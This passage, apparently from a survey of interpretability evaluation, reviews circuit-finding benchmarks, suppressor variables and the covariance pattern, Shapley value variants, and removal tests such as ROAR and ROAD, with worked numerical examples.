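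*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. Because the experimenter wrote the program, they know what every component does. But compiled models differ greatly from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and that it never stores several features in the same units, which trained networks are thought to do. A method could succeed on a compiled model because the model contains nothing except the circuit that implements the program.

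Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. Their training method compares the network with the program it should implement. They run both on one input, but replace the value of one component with the value it would have for a different input, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's. This alone leaves a loophole, because components outside the intended circuit can do part of the work. Their stricter version also swaps the values of those outside components and penalises any change in the output. They trained the 16 main models until both kinds of test succeeded every time on held-out data. (Outside components may still add a constant to the output or matter for unusual inputs.)

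They then tested five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections and keeps those whose removal changes the output, clearly beat a method that learns which components to switch off. This difference was much less clear in an earlier comparison on models without known circuits. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from a gradient, did poorly, but a version that averages gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does, was a strong competitor to ACDC. A purely local gradient is thus also a weak measure inside the network, when the ground truth is the effect of replacing a component's value completely.

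These transformers are small, and each performs a single task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark around four ordinary language models, the largest with eight billion parameters, and one model with a known circuit. Only the last allows a direct check of which connections a method gets right. For the other four, they use a measure of faithfulness:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

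Here $m$ is how much higher the model scores the correct answer than the answer that would be correct for an altered input. $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with every component outside the circuit set to its value on the altered input, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all components set that way. If $m$ is 4 for $N$, $-4$ for $\varnothing$ and 2 for $C$ (invented numbers), faithfulness is $(2-(-4))/(4-(-4)) = 6/8$, or 0.75.

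Here too, the ranking can depend on the definition. Some components work against the correct answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can have a faithfulness above 1. Mueller and colleagues report two metrics. One rewards faithfulness above 1 and is meant for people who want to know what helps the model succeed. The other penalises any distance from 1 and is meant for people who want to know everything the model does.

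On this benchmark, attribution-based methods and methods that learn which components to keep did best at finding circuits. A second set of tests measures how well methods locate an intermediate quantity that the model needs for the task. A method that learns from labelled examples did best on these tests, while sparse autoencoders, which LLM Forensics used to find backdoor features, were no better than the network's raw units. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on the same benchmark, circuit finding improved when entrants combined several methods or discarded components with unstable effects. The competition scored circuits by the area under the faithfulness curve, so a better score means a circuit preserves more of the model's behaviour. Researchers can check whether it also contains the right connections only on a model whose circuit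 somebody built.

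## Features the model uses and features related to the outcome

Suppose a hospital wants to detect a signal $s$ that is $+1$ in patients with a disease and $-1$ in everyone else. One sensor records $a = s + n$, where $n$ is electrical noise. A second sensor, attached where the signal does not reach, records only the noise, $b = n$. A model that computes $a - b$ recovers $s$ exactly and diagnoses every patient correctly. The reading $b$ on its own carries no information about who is ill, yet the model gives it as much weight as $a$.

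The feature $b$ is a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the outcome but improves prediction, because it lets the model cancel noise in another feature. Researchers disagree about whether a correct explanation should mark $b$ as important. By most of the definitions in the previous section it is important, because the model's output changes when $b$ changes. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that marking it as important is a mistake for the purposes explanations usually serve.

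Variables other than noise sensors can also be suppressors. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model corrects for age, which makes age a suppressor. Background pixels in a photograph can also act as suppressors, because they can show the lighting and so help a network estimate the object's brightness.

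They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property. If a method marks feature $x_j$ as important, then $x_j$ must be statistically associated with the outcome $y$:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

The symbol $\perp$ means independence, so knowing $x_j$ does not change the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The requirement allows a method to leave out features associated with the outcome, so a useless method that scores every feature zero would satisfy it.

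### When the unrelated feature gets the larger weight

Two sensors rarely pick up identical noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, therefore let $a = s + n_1$ and $b = n_2$, where the two noises are Gaussian with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $c$. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the weights of the best possible classifier are

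$$w_a = \alpha, \qquad w_b = -\alpha\, c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,\sigma_1/\sigma_2)^2}}$$

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, $c\,\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ is about 1.01, so the weights are about 0.70 and $-0.71$. The feature unrelated to the disease has the weight that is larger in magnitude. Using that feature raises the classifier's accuracy from 87%, with $a$ alone, to about 97%. Trusting only the top-ranked features does not help, because a second sensor with lower variance would need an even larger weight to cancel the same noise.

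Several common methods give $b$ credit here for much the same reason:

- The gradient of a linear model is simply its weights, $(0.70, -0.71)$.
- LIME fits a linear model to the outputs of a model that is already linear, so it recovers roughly the same weights.
- Integrated Gradients multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from the baseline. (Wilming and colleagues print a formula with squared inputs, which cannot be right for a constant slope, but $b$ gets a non-zero score in both versions.)
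- SHAP in its usual form replaces missing features with values drawn from the whole dataset. Both features average zero, so the scores are $0.70a$ and $-0.71b$.

In the noise-cancelling model $a - b$, SHAP can give all the credit for a correct diagnosis to $b$, the sensor that cannot detect the disease. If a patient has $s = 1$ at a moment when $n = -1$, the readings are $a = 0$ and $b = -1$, and the output is 1. SHAP gives $a$ a score of 0 and $b$ a score of 1.

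A removal test would not reveal the problem. Wilming and colleagues analyse one such test, pixel flipping. In the Gaussian example, setting the weight of $b$ to zero raises the mean squared error from 0.23 to 0.48, while setting the weight of $a$ to zero raises it to 1.25. The test ranks the two features in a sensible order, but it still rates $b$ as important.

The covariance pattern, which Haufe and others introduced in 2014 for linear models of brain data, gives $b$ exactly zero. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output:

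$$\mathrm{pattern}_j = \mathrm{Cov}\big(x_j, f(x)\big)$$

For $a - b$, the output is $s$, which is independent of the noise, so its covariance with $b$ is zero. In the Gaussian example, the best weight for $b$ also makes the output uncorrelated with $b$. The noises in $a$ and $b$ have a covariance of 0.506 and $b$ has a variance of 0.5, so the pattern for $b$ is $0.703 \times 0.506 - 0.711 \times 0.5$, which is zero up to rounding. The pattern for $a$ is about 0.91.

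The weights specify how the model computes its output from the features, while the pattern shows which features vary with that output. Calculating the pattern requires the data as well as the model.

### Images with a distractor

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) built the same situation into images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal is a blob in the upper left corner and another in the lower left, and its sign depends on the class. A distractor of random strength covers the upper left and upper right corners. A classifier can use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left one, where it overlaps the signal. The ground truth contains only the signal pixels, so any importance assigned to the right half of the image is a false positive.

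They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfect at the highest strength. They scored the maps by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen non-signal pixel. LIME levelled off at about 0.6, only slightly above the 0.5 of a random map. So did permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures the loss of accuracy. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, and the covariance pattern approached 1. In an example dataset, LRP and permutation importance scored the upper right corner, which contains no signal, higher than the lower left, which contains only signal and background noise.

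The pattern was almost certain to succeed, because in linear data of this kind it estimates the same signal pattern that defines the truth. The gradient has a similar advantage in a benchmark that defines the truth as a slope. PatternNet, which extends the pattern to neural networks, also did very well, but Wilming and colleagues noticed that its maps for single images barely resembled those images and closely matched its average map. Such maps would do little to explain why a model made a particular prediction.

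### XAI-TRIS

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, moved on to problems that mostly require a nonlinear model. The images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks, as in the game Tetris. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, the image contains either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
- In the multiplicative task, the same shapes multiply the background instead.
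- In the moving task, a T or an L appears anywhere, rotated by any number of quarter turns.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each with a positive or negative sign, and the class depends on whether the signs match.

Each task comes with three backgrounds, which makes twelve datasets of 40,000 images each. The backgrounds are noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, the same noise after smoothing, and ImageNet photographs. Smoothing turns background pixels into suppressors because it makes the noise beside a shape resemble the noise underneath it. A network can then estimate the hidden noise from the neighbouring pixels and subtract it.

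Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, wherever the model could solve the task. One of their metrics is the share of a map's total importance that falls on the correct pixels. Another is based on the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to shift the map's importance onto the correct pixels, where work is the amount of importance moved times the distance. They divide this by the largest possible distance in the image, about 89 pixels, and subtract the result from 1. A map whose importance was all nine pixels away from the correct pixels would still score 0.90, so a high score does not mean that the importance is on the correct pixels.

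No method was best overall, and most scored about the same on a given task and model. LIME often produced maps that made no sense. PatternNet and its variant PatternAttribution did well on the linear task and best on XOR, where both shapes stay in place. They did poorly when the shapes moved. Networks with different designs had similar accuracy but very different explanations. Scores were usually lower with smoothed noise than with independent noise, as Clark and colleagues had predicted.

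The comparison between backgrounds is partly confounded because the strength of the shapes was adjusted separately for each one. In the moving task, the shape's share of the image was 0.575 with independent noise and 0.375 with smoothed noise. A fainter shape could lower the scores even without suppressors.

The comparison also included two edge detectors, the Sobel and Laplace filters. With smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly every attribution method on the moving and XOR tasks. This reflects poorly on the attribution methods, but it also reveals a weakness of the benchmark. The filter doesn't use the model, so it can't explain it, and its high score can only mean that it found the shape. Sharp shapes on a smooth background are the easiest for edge detectors to find.

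#### What counts as association in an XOR task

The XOR task is a problem for the statistical association property. A T is equally likely to be positive or negative in either class, so no pixel in it is associated with the label on its own. Taken literally, the property would be violated by any method that marked the pixels that determine the answer. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting features that are linked to the label by construction.

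Testing whether a feature becomes informative once the other features are known does not repair the definition, because the sign of the T and the noise reading $b$ both pass. Each is uninformative alone, but the sign of the T becomes informative given the sign of the L, and $b$ becomes informative about the disease given $a$. Telling the two cases apart requires knowledge of how the data arose. Experimenters have that knowledge for a synthetic dataset, but a hospital with a table of patient records may not.

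#### A public platform

Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe a prototype website for such tests in *EXACT*. Researchers download training data and a trained model, then upload the code of their explanation method. The server runs the code on hidden test images and adds the scores to a public leaderboard. The prototype started with XAI-TRIS, and Clark and colleagues planned to add the two-blob images and a set of brain scans with artificial lesions.

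All the methods explain the same trained models, which makes the comparison fairer. But Clark and colleagues acknowledge that these models should ideally rely only on the ground-truth pixels and in practice also use suppressors. A method that correctly identifies the suppressors as used by the model therefore scores lower. In the Gaussian example, a map showing the model's exact weights would assign only half of the total importance to the correct feature.

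### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapted the covariance pattern to single predictions of nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a simple linear model around the input, as LIME does, with weights $w$. It then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those near the input, and calculates how each feature varies with the linear model's output $\tilde y = w \cdot x$:

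$$\mathrm{score}_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the result stable when there are few nearby examples.

Their small demonstration combines XOR with a suppressor. Two independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ determine the class, which is positive if they have the same sign. The model's inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $d$ is noise. It can compute the product of the signals as $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, whose gradient is $(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$. At $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$ the gradient is $(1, 2, 1)$, so $x_3$, which is pure noise, gets the same score as $x_1$. The covariance of $x_3$ with $\tilde y$ is proportional to $w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 1 - 2 + 1 = 0$, and PatternLocal gives scores proportional to $(1, 2, 0)$.

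This calculation assumes that the features vary together near the input as they do in the whole dataset, which is roughly true for a large neighbourhood. In a very small, round neighbourhood, the data vary about equally in all directions, so PatternLocal returns the original weights, including the weight on the noise. A smaller neighbourhood therefore describes a single prediction more precisely but makes PatternLocal less effective at removing suppressors.

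PatternLocal was clearly better than the other attribution methods on the XOR and moving tasks of XAI-TRIS, but the edge filters matched or beat it with moving shapes on smoothed noise. In a smaller XOR task, Gjølbye and colleagues held the shape's strength constant and gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. Every method except PatternLocal got worse. This result is better evidence about suppressors than the original comparison between backgrounds.

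However, like Arras and colleagues, they tuned the methods' settings to match the ground truth. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and the plain gradient had none.

The results on brain scans were mixed. Each scan contains three to five artificial lesions, and a network has to tell whether they are round or irregular. In the table, "distance" is the earth mover's distance as a fraction of the maximum, and "outside" is the share of importance outside the lesions. The last two columns count only importance above 0.9 on each map's own scale. Lower numbers are better in every column.

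| Method | All scores: distance | All scores: outside | Top scores: distance | Top scores: outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

PatternLocal ranked second to last when all scores counted. It had the smallest distance when only the top scores counted, but 83% of its importance still lay outside the lesions, compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients. The Integrated Gradients figure varied greatly from scan to scan. PatternLocal and LIME scored whole patches of the image here, which limits how precisely they can mark a lesion. PatternLocal improved on LIME throughout, so the conversion helps, but it does not make PatternLocal the best choice for these scans.

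### The argument for requiring association

Haufe and colleagues write that people want explanations so they can check a model or its training data, discover scientific relationships, or find out what to change to get a better outcome. In each case, they argue, the user assumes that an important feature is related to the outcome.

The paper that introduced LIME gives the example of a doctor who is told that a model predicted flu because of the patient's sneezing and headache, and who can then decide whether to trust the prediction. If the explanation highlights a suppressor such as age, the doctor may reject a sound model because age has nothing to do with the disease, or may wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor. A biologist may spend months studying a gene that the model used only to correct for noise in another gene.

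In their hiring example, a model puts weight on an applicant's sex. The model may be using a link between sex and job performance in the training data, or it may be correcting for the influence of sex on another feature, such as a biased test score. Sex could get a high attribution score in either case, but an auditor would react to the two cases very differently.

They argue that the usual safeguards miss the problem. Removal tests count suppressors as important, as the pixel-flipping calculation showed. Axioms such as "a feature that the function ignores gets zero" concern only the function and do not define a correct explanation. Human judges can reject a true explanation that surprises them or accept a false one that fits their beliefs. Using a simple model does not solve the problem either, because people can read the formula $a - b$ and still misunderstand the role of $b$. If $a$ and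 $b$ were independent measurements of a disease, the same weights would mean that the model was combining two pieces of evidence, and the formula alone cannot distinguish this from using $b$ to cancel noise.

They trace all this to the order in which researchers work. Someone invents an algorithm, applies it to a few datasets, and takes "importance" to mean whatever the algorithm computes. They want developers to find out first what users need to know and state this as a formal problem. Developers would then design a method, analyse it mathematically, test it against ground truth, and address robustness and presentation last.

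I see no flaw in the claim that people misread suppressors, but association is a weak guarantee. Haufe and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. In the hospital example, the reading $a$ is strongly associated with the disease, but changing the reading would not cure anyone. Someone looking for a treatment needs to know causes, which they can't learn from the model or the covariance pattern.

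### The argument for features the model uses

An engineer at the hospital may instead want to know what happens if the second sensor fails. With $s = 1$ and $n = 0.5$, the readings are $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.5$, and the output is 1. If the real noise rises to 2, the readings become 3 and 2, and the output stays at 1. But if the noise stays at 0.5 and a faulty sensor reports $b = 2$, the output falls to $-0.5$ and the diagnosis flips. The engineer would miss this risk if an explanation gave $b$ zero importance, yet a benchmark based on association would count an explanation that correctly gave $b$ importance as wrong.

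Changing only the suppressor's value in the input to such a model changes the output. Haufe and colleagues write that changing the suppressor would leave the output unchanged, but that is true only of changing the noise in the world, which reaches both sensors. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) draw this distinction between the true features of an object and the inputs to an algorithm in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The inputs cause the output whatever the causal relations in the outside world. To measure an input's effect, they argue, one should set it to a value and leave the other inputs as they were.

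This distinction affects how to compute Shapley values, which require the model's average output when only some features are known. The interventional version fixes the known features and draws the others from the whole dataset. The conditional version draws the others only from cases that match the known features. Janzing and colleagues show that the conditional version can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Suppose a model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, which always equals $x_1$, and both are 0 or 1 equally often. At $(1, 1)$, the output is 0.5 above average. The interventional version credits $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $(0.5, 0)$, while the conditional version credits them with $(0.25, 0.25)$, so $x_2$ gets half of the credit.

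Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that each version suits a different use. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then simulated applicants changing their features to the average one at a time, in order of importance under each version. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average. That property is also the reason to use the interventional score when an applicant asks what would change the bank's decision.

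Chen and colleagues' other experiment favours conditional Shapley values. They used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They then fitted a type of linear model that picks a few features from each correlated group, and it sometimes picked the wrong gene. Conditional Shapley values spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 true genes. Chen and colleagues also point out that these values can reveal when a sensitive attribute that developers removed from a model still influences it through correlated features.

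The split between the interventional and conditional versions has lasted. Sarpong and Commey associate the interventional version with debugging and the conditional one with prediction under the observed data. They also report an objection from risk management, where Aas, Jullum and Løland warned that the interventional version evaluates a model on combinations of features that never occur. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both versions in a fairness audit of income predictions.

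However, being "true to the data" in this sense does not satisfy Haufe and colleagues' requirement. If the noise is always $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, then for the patient with $a = 0$ and $b = -1$, knowing either $a$ or $b$ alone leaves both diagnoses equally likely, while knowing both reveals the disease. The conditional Shapley values are therefore $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the noise sensor still gets half the credit.

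### Which definition answers which question

The following table compares three kinds of feature for which the definitions give different answers. The XOR row assumes two independent features, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and a model that multiplies them.

| Feature | Model uses it | Associated with the outcome on its own | Interventional Shapley | Conditional Shapley | Covariance pattern |
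|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that the model subtracts | Yes | No | Credit | Credit | None |
| Ignored copy of a useful feature | No | Yes | None | Credit | Credit |
| One half of an XOR pair | Yes | No | Credit | Credit | None |

The model's use of an input is the relevant ground truth when the question is whether changing that input alone would change the output. Developers need this information to find unused features or fragile sensors, and rejected loan applicants need it to know what would change the decision. Association is the better guide for finding which measurements carry information about a disease, and crediting the noise sensor is then a mistake. The covariance pattern can help find such measurements, but it would miss the XOR pair.

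An auditor may need to know both whether a model uses a feature and whether its output is related to that feature. Suppose $b$ records a protected attribute and $a$ is a test score that this attribute distorts. The model $a - b$ uses the attribute to remove the distortion, so its output is independent of the attribute. If the auditor sees the weight on $b$ and has the developers delete it, the remaining model returns $a$, which does depend on the attribute. An attribution map that highlights $b$ correctly shows that the model uses it, but the auditor also has to measure how the output varies with $b$ across real applicants before interpreting the map.

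## Removing features and measuring the change

Most models in everyday use have no planted features or handwritten weights, but testers can still run a removal test on them using only the model and an attribution map. They delete the features with the highest scores on the map and treat a large fall in the model's output as a sign that the model relies on those features.

### Deletion and insertion curves

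Testers usually remove features a few at a time. Let $x_k$ be the input without its $k$ highest-scored features, and let $f$ be the output that the map explains. The deletion curve plots $f(x_k)$ against $k$. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, summarise the area under the curve by its average height over $L$ steps:

$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x_k)$$

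A low deletion value is good because it means the output fell early. In an invented example, an image has four patches and the score for "heron" starts at 0.9. If removing the patches in a map's order lowers the score to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the deletion value is the average of those four scores, 0.20. The reverse order might give 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.525.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed deletion and its counterpart, insertion. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the highest-scored pixels first, so a good map makes the output rise early and gives a large area under the curve. If both tests run through the whole image, adding the $k$ highest-scored pixels is the same as removing all the others, so the insertion curve is the deletion curve of the reversed ranking, read backwards.

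The two tests differ more in practice because testers often stop early. Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15% of the pixels, to stay close to real photographs. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion for a similar reason, since insertion starts from a black image that is far from any photograph. The choice of test also affects which method scores best, as the sharp maps of that paper's own method did best on deletion, while RISE's more spread-out maps did best on insertion.

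### What a fall in the output can mean

The output may fall because the altered image is out-of-distribution. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, by Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), measured this effect. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered this way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still held enough information for most of the correct answers, so much of the first network's drop in accuracy probably came from the unfamiliar input.

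No replacement value avoids the problem completely. Gevaert and colleagues point out that the average colour barely changes a pixel that was already close to it, random noise adds sharp artefacts, and blurring can leave information behind. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between results using the average colour and results using random noise was 0.85 for deletion but only 0.54 for insertion.

A flat curve can mislead too, because several sets of features may each be enough for the prediction. Suppose a network gives "heron" a score of 1 if the beak or the legs are visible, and 0 otherwise. A map ranks four patches in the order beak, sky, water, legs. Its deletion scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.75, whereas a map that ranked the beak and legs first would get 0.25. On insertion, the first map gets a perfect 1, because the beak alone is enough. A map can therefore score well on insertion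 by ranking one sufficient set of features first, but to score well on deletion it also has to give a high rank to at least one feature from every other sufficient set.

### ROAR retrains the model after each removal

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar inputs. They compute an attribution map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scored pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on such images, a loss of accuracy should mean that the removed pixels held useful information.

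They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carry a signal about the label. All 16 also contain shared noise much stronger than the signal. They tested the worst possible ranking, which removes the twelve features without a signal first. Without retraining, their linear model's accuracy soon fell, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, its accuracy held up until those twelve features were gone.

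Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, but the twelve features are suppressor variables, so removing them does break the original model. ROAR correctly identifies which features carry information about the label, while the test without retraining is more accurate about which features the model uses.

The main experiment tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three image datasets, with five networks trained for each setting. The table gives the average accuracy on ImageNet after 90% of the pixels were removed, so lower accuracy is better.

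| Ranking used for removal | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Sobel edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% |

Three well-known methods did worse than random scores, while VarGrad and SmoothGrad with squared gradients did far better. The sign of the scores, which is also a confounding factor in BackX, explains a little of this. When Hooker and colleagues removed the signs by squaring the three methods' scores before ranking, all three did slightly better than random. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which doesn't square the gradients, was no better than a single gradient and often worse.

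### The retrained network is a different model

ROAR evaluates attribution maps of the original network by measuring the accuracy of new networks. Suppose a network recognises horses only by a photographer's watermark. A correct map highlights the watermark, and ROAR removes it. The new network learns to recognise the horses themselves and is just as accurate as the original, so the correct map gets the worst possible result. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because they think it measures which features are informative in the data, not which ones a particular model uses.

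Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. They also concede that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of some information is gone. They remove pixels in several stages so that a sudden late drop can reveal this redundancy.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows with a small example that a map can score well on ROAR while containing no information about the model. The label equals a feature $x_1$, and $x_2$ is an unrelated coin flip. One set of maps correctly reports whether a given model relies on $x_1$ or $x_2$. Another set always ranks $x_1$ first, regardless of which feature the model relies on. The second set scores better on ROAR because removing $x_1$ always destroys the information about the label.

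### ROAD fills the gaps instead

The shape or position of the removed area can also reveal the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that has to classify an object as being on the left or the right. A good map leads the tester to blank out the object, but a retrained network can get the answer from the position of the blank area, so its accuracy stays high and the good map scores badly.

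They write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ for the image after the gaps have a new colour. The mutual information $I(x';C)$ measures how much the altered image reveals about the class:

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The test should measure the first term on the right, which is the information the remaining pixels provide once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask adds to the altered image. If all the gaps have the same fixed colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and doesn't offset the second.

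This leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks without any of the original pixels. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on full images.

Their alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the gaps hard to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each diagonal one by 1/12. If some neighbours are also missing, the averages form a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. ROAD then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages.

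With this filling, retraining the network hardly changed the rankings of eight attribution methods. The rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84 when the highest-scored pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the lowest-scored were removed first, up from 0.15 and 0.09 with a fixed colour. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. Skipping it also means that ROAD tests the same network that the maps explain.

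The two orders of removal also agreed better with each other. Without retraining, their correlation rose from 0.01 to 0.58. This agreement shows that the test is more stable, but two tests can also agree because they share a bias.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) instead fine-tunes the model so that altered inputs are less unlike its training data. Fine-tuning usually changes a network less than training from scratch does, but the tester still measures an altered model.

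### Blurring a map improves its result

Song and colleagues found a bias that ROAR and ROAD share. They removed random pixels from bird photographs, either scattered over the image or in one solid rectangle, without using any information about the network. With half the pixels removed, retrained networks were 71% accurate when the gaps were scattered and 28% accurate when they formed a rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62% and 5%. Intact pixels near a scattered gap show roughly what is missing, but a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

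They then blurred the maps of real attribution methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81. Before this blurring, the maps' roughness alone accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy across methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own method's maps brought them level with Grad-CAM on ROAR.

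This makes the success of VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad hard to interpret. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels spread across the image. Some of the large difference in their table may therefore come from the shape of the removed area. Shape is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the maps still have to place that area over the object.

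### Results from one dataset may not hold on another

Gevaert and colleagues ran removal tests and several other metrics on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Among other methods, they compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, which is based on DeepLIFT but takes more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better for 60 to 80% of the images on most metrics. On CIFAR-10, the two were much closer. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, DeepLIFT did better for most images on almost every metric.

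The metrics also correlated only weakly with one another, so a method's rank depended on the test as well as the dataset. Even results on the randomisation test varied between datasets. XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image, passed on MNIST but failed on others.

Gevaert and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation for each use instead of relying on published rankings. They used a small network for the digits and deeper ones for the photographs, so some of the variation may come from the networks and not the data, but their recommendation applies in either case.

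Repeating the evaluation may not show clearly which attribution method is best. Katakam ran ROAR on two real tables, one about income and one about credit card defaults. The areas under the accuracy curves for five methods ranged from 0.394 to 0.401 on the income data and from 0.374 to 0.383 on the credit card data. Katakam's own method came last on the income data, although it had the highest rank correlations on the artificial tables with known importance. One reason may be that this version of ROAR averages the scores over all the training rows and removes the same features from each, so it cannot measure how well a method explains individual predictions.

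### LEMNA brings removal tests to security

*LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) introduced an explanation method for security software and used removal tests to evaluate it on two kinds of classifier. One is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence in order. It takes up to 200 bytes of machine code from a compiled program and finds where each function begins, a basic step in working out what the program does without its source code. The other is an ordinary network that detects malicious PDF files from 135 yes-or-no features, such as whether the file contains JavaScript. Both were at least 98.6% accurate.

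Guo and colleagues argue that LIME makes two assumptions that fail on binary code. The first is that features are independent, but the meaning of a byte depends on its neighbours. Functions often begin with the bytes 55 89 e5 (in hexadecimal), for example, but 89 also occurs in many other places. The second is that a single linear model can describe the classifier near the input. If the classifier's decision boundary bends sharply there, many of LIME's altered inputs fall outside the region where that model is accurate.

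LEMNA starts, as LIME does, with altered copies of the input and the classifier's output $y$ for each. It then fits a mixture of $K$ linear models:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,(\beta_k \cdot x + \epsilon_k)$$

Here $\beta_k$ contains the feature weights of model $k$, $\pi_k$ is the model's share of the mixture, and $\epsilon_k$ is random error. The fitting procedure assigns the altered copies to the linear models, refits each model to its own copies, and repeats both steps until the results change little. Guo and colleagues used 500 copies and six models. The attribution scores are the weights of the model that best matches the classifier near the input.

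A constraint called the fused lasso handles the dependence between neighbours. It limits the total difference between adjacent weights in each linear model:

$$\sum_{j=2}^{d} |\beta_{kj} - \beta_{k(j-1)}| \le S$$

The differences between adjacent weights add up to 6 for $(0, 3, 3, 0)$ and 9 for $(3, 0, 3, 0)$, so the constraint favours groups of adjacent features. Guo and colleagues set $S$ to 0.0001 for machine code, which keeps adjacent weights close together, and to 10,000 for PDF features, which in effect turns the constraint off. The constraint helps if important bytes come in groups, but it can raise the scores of unimportant neighbours if only one byte matters.

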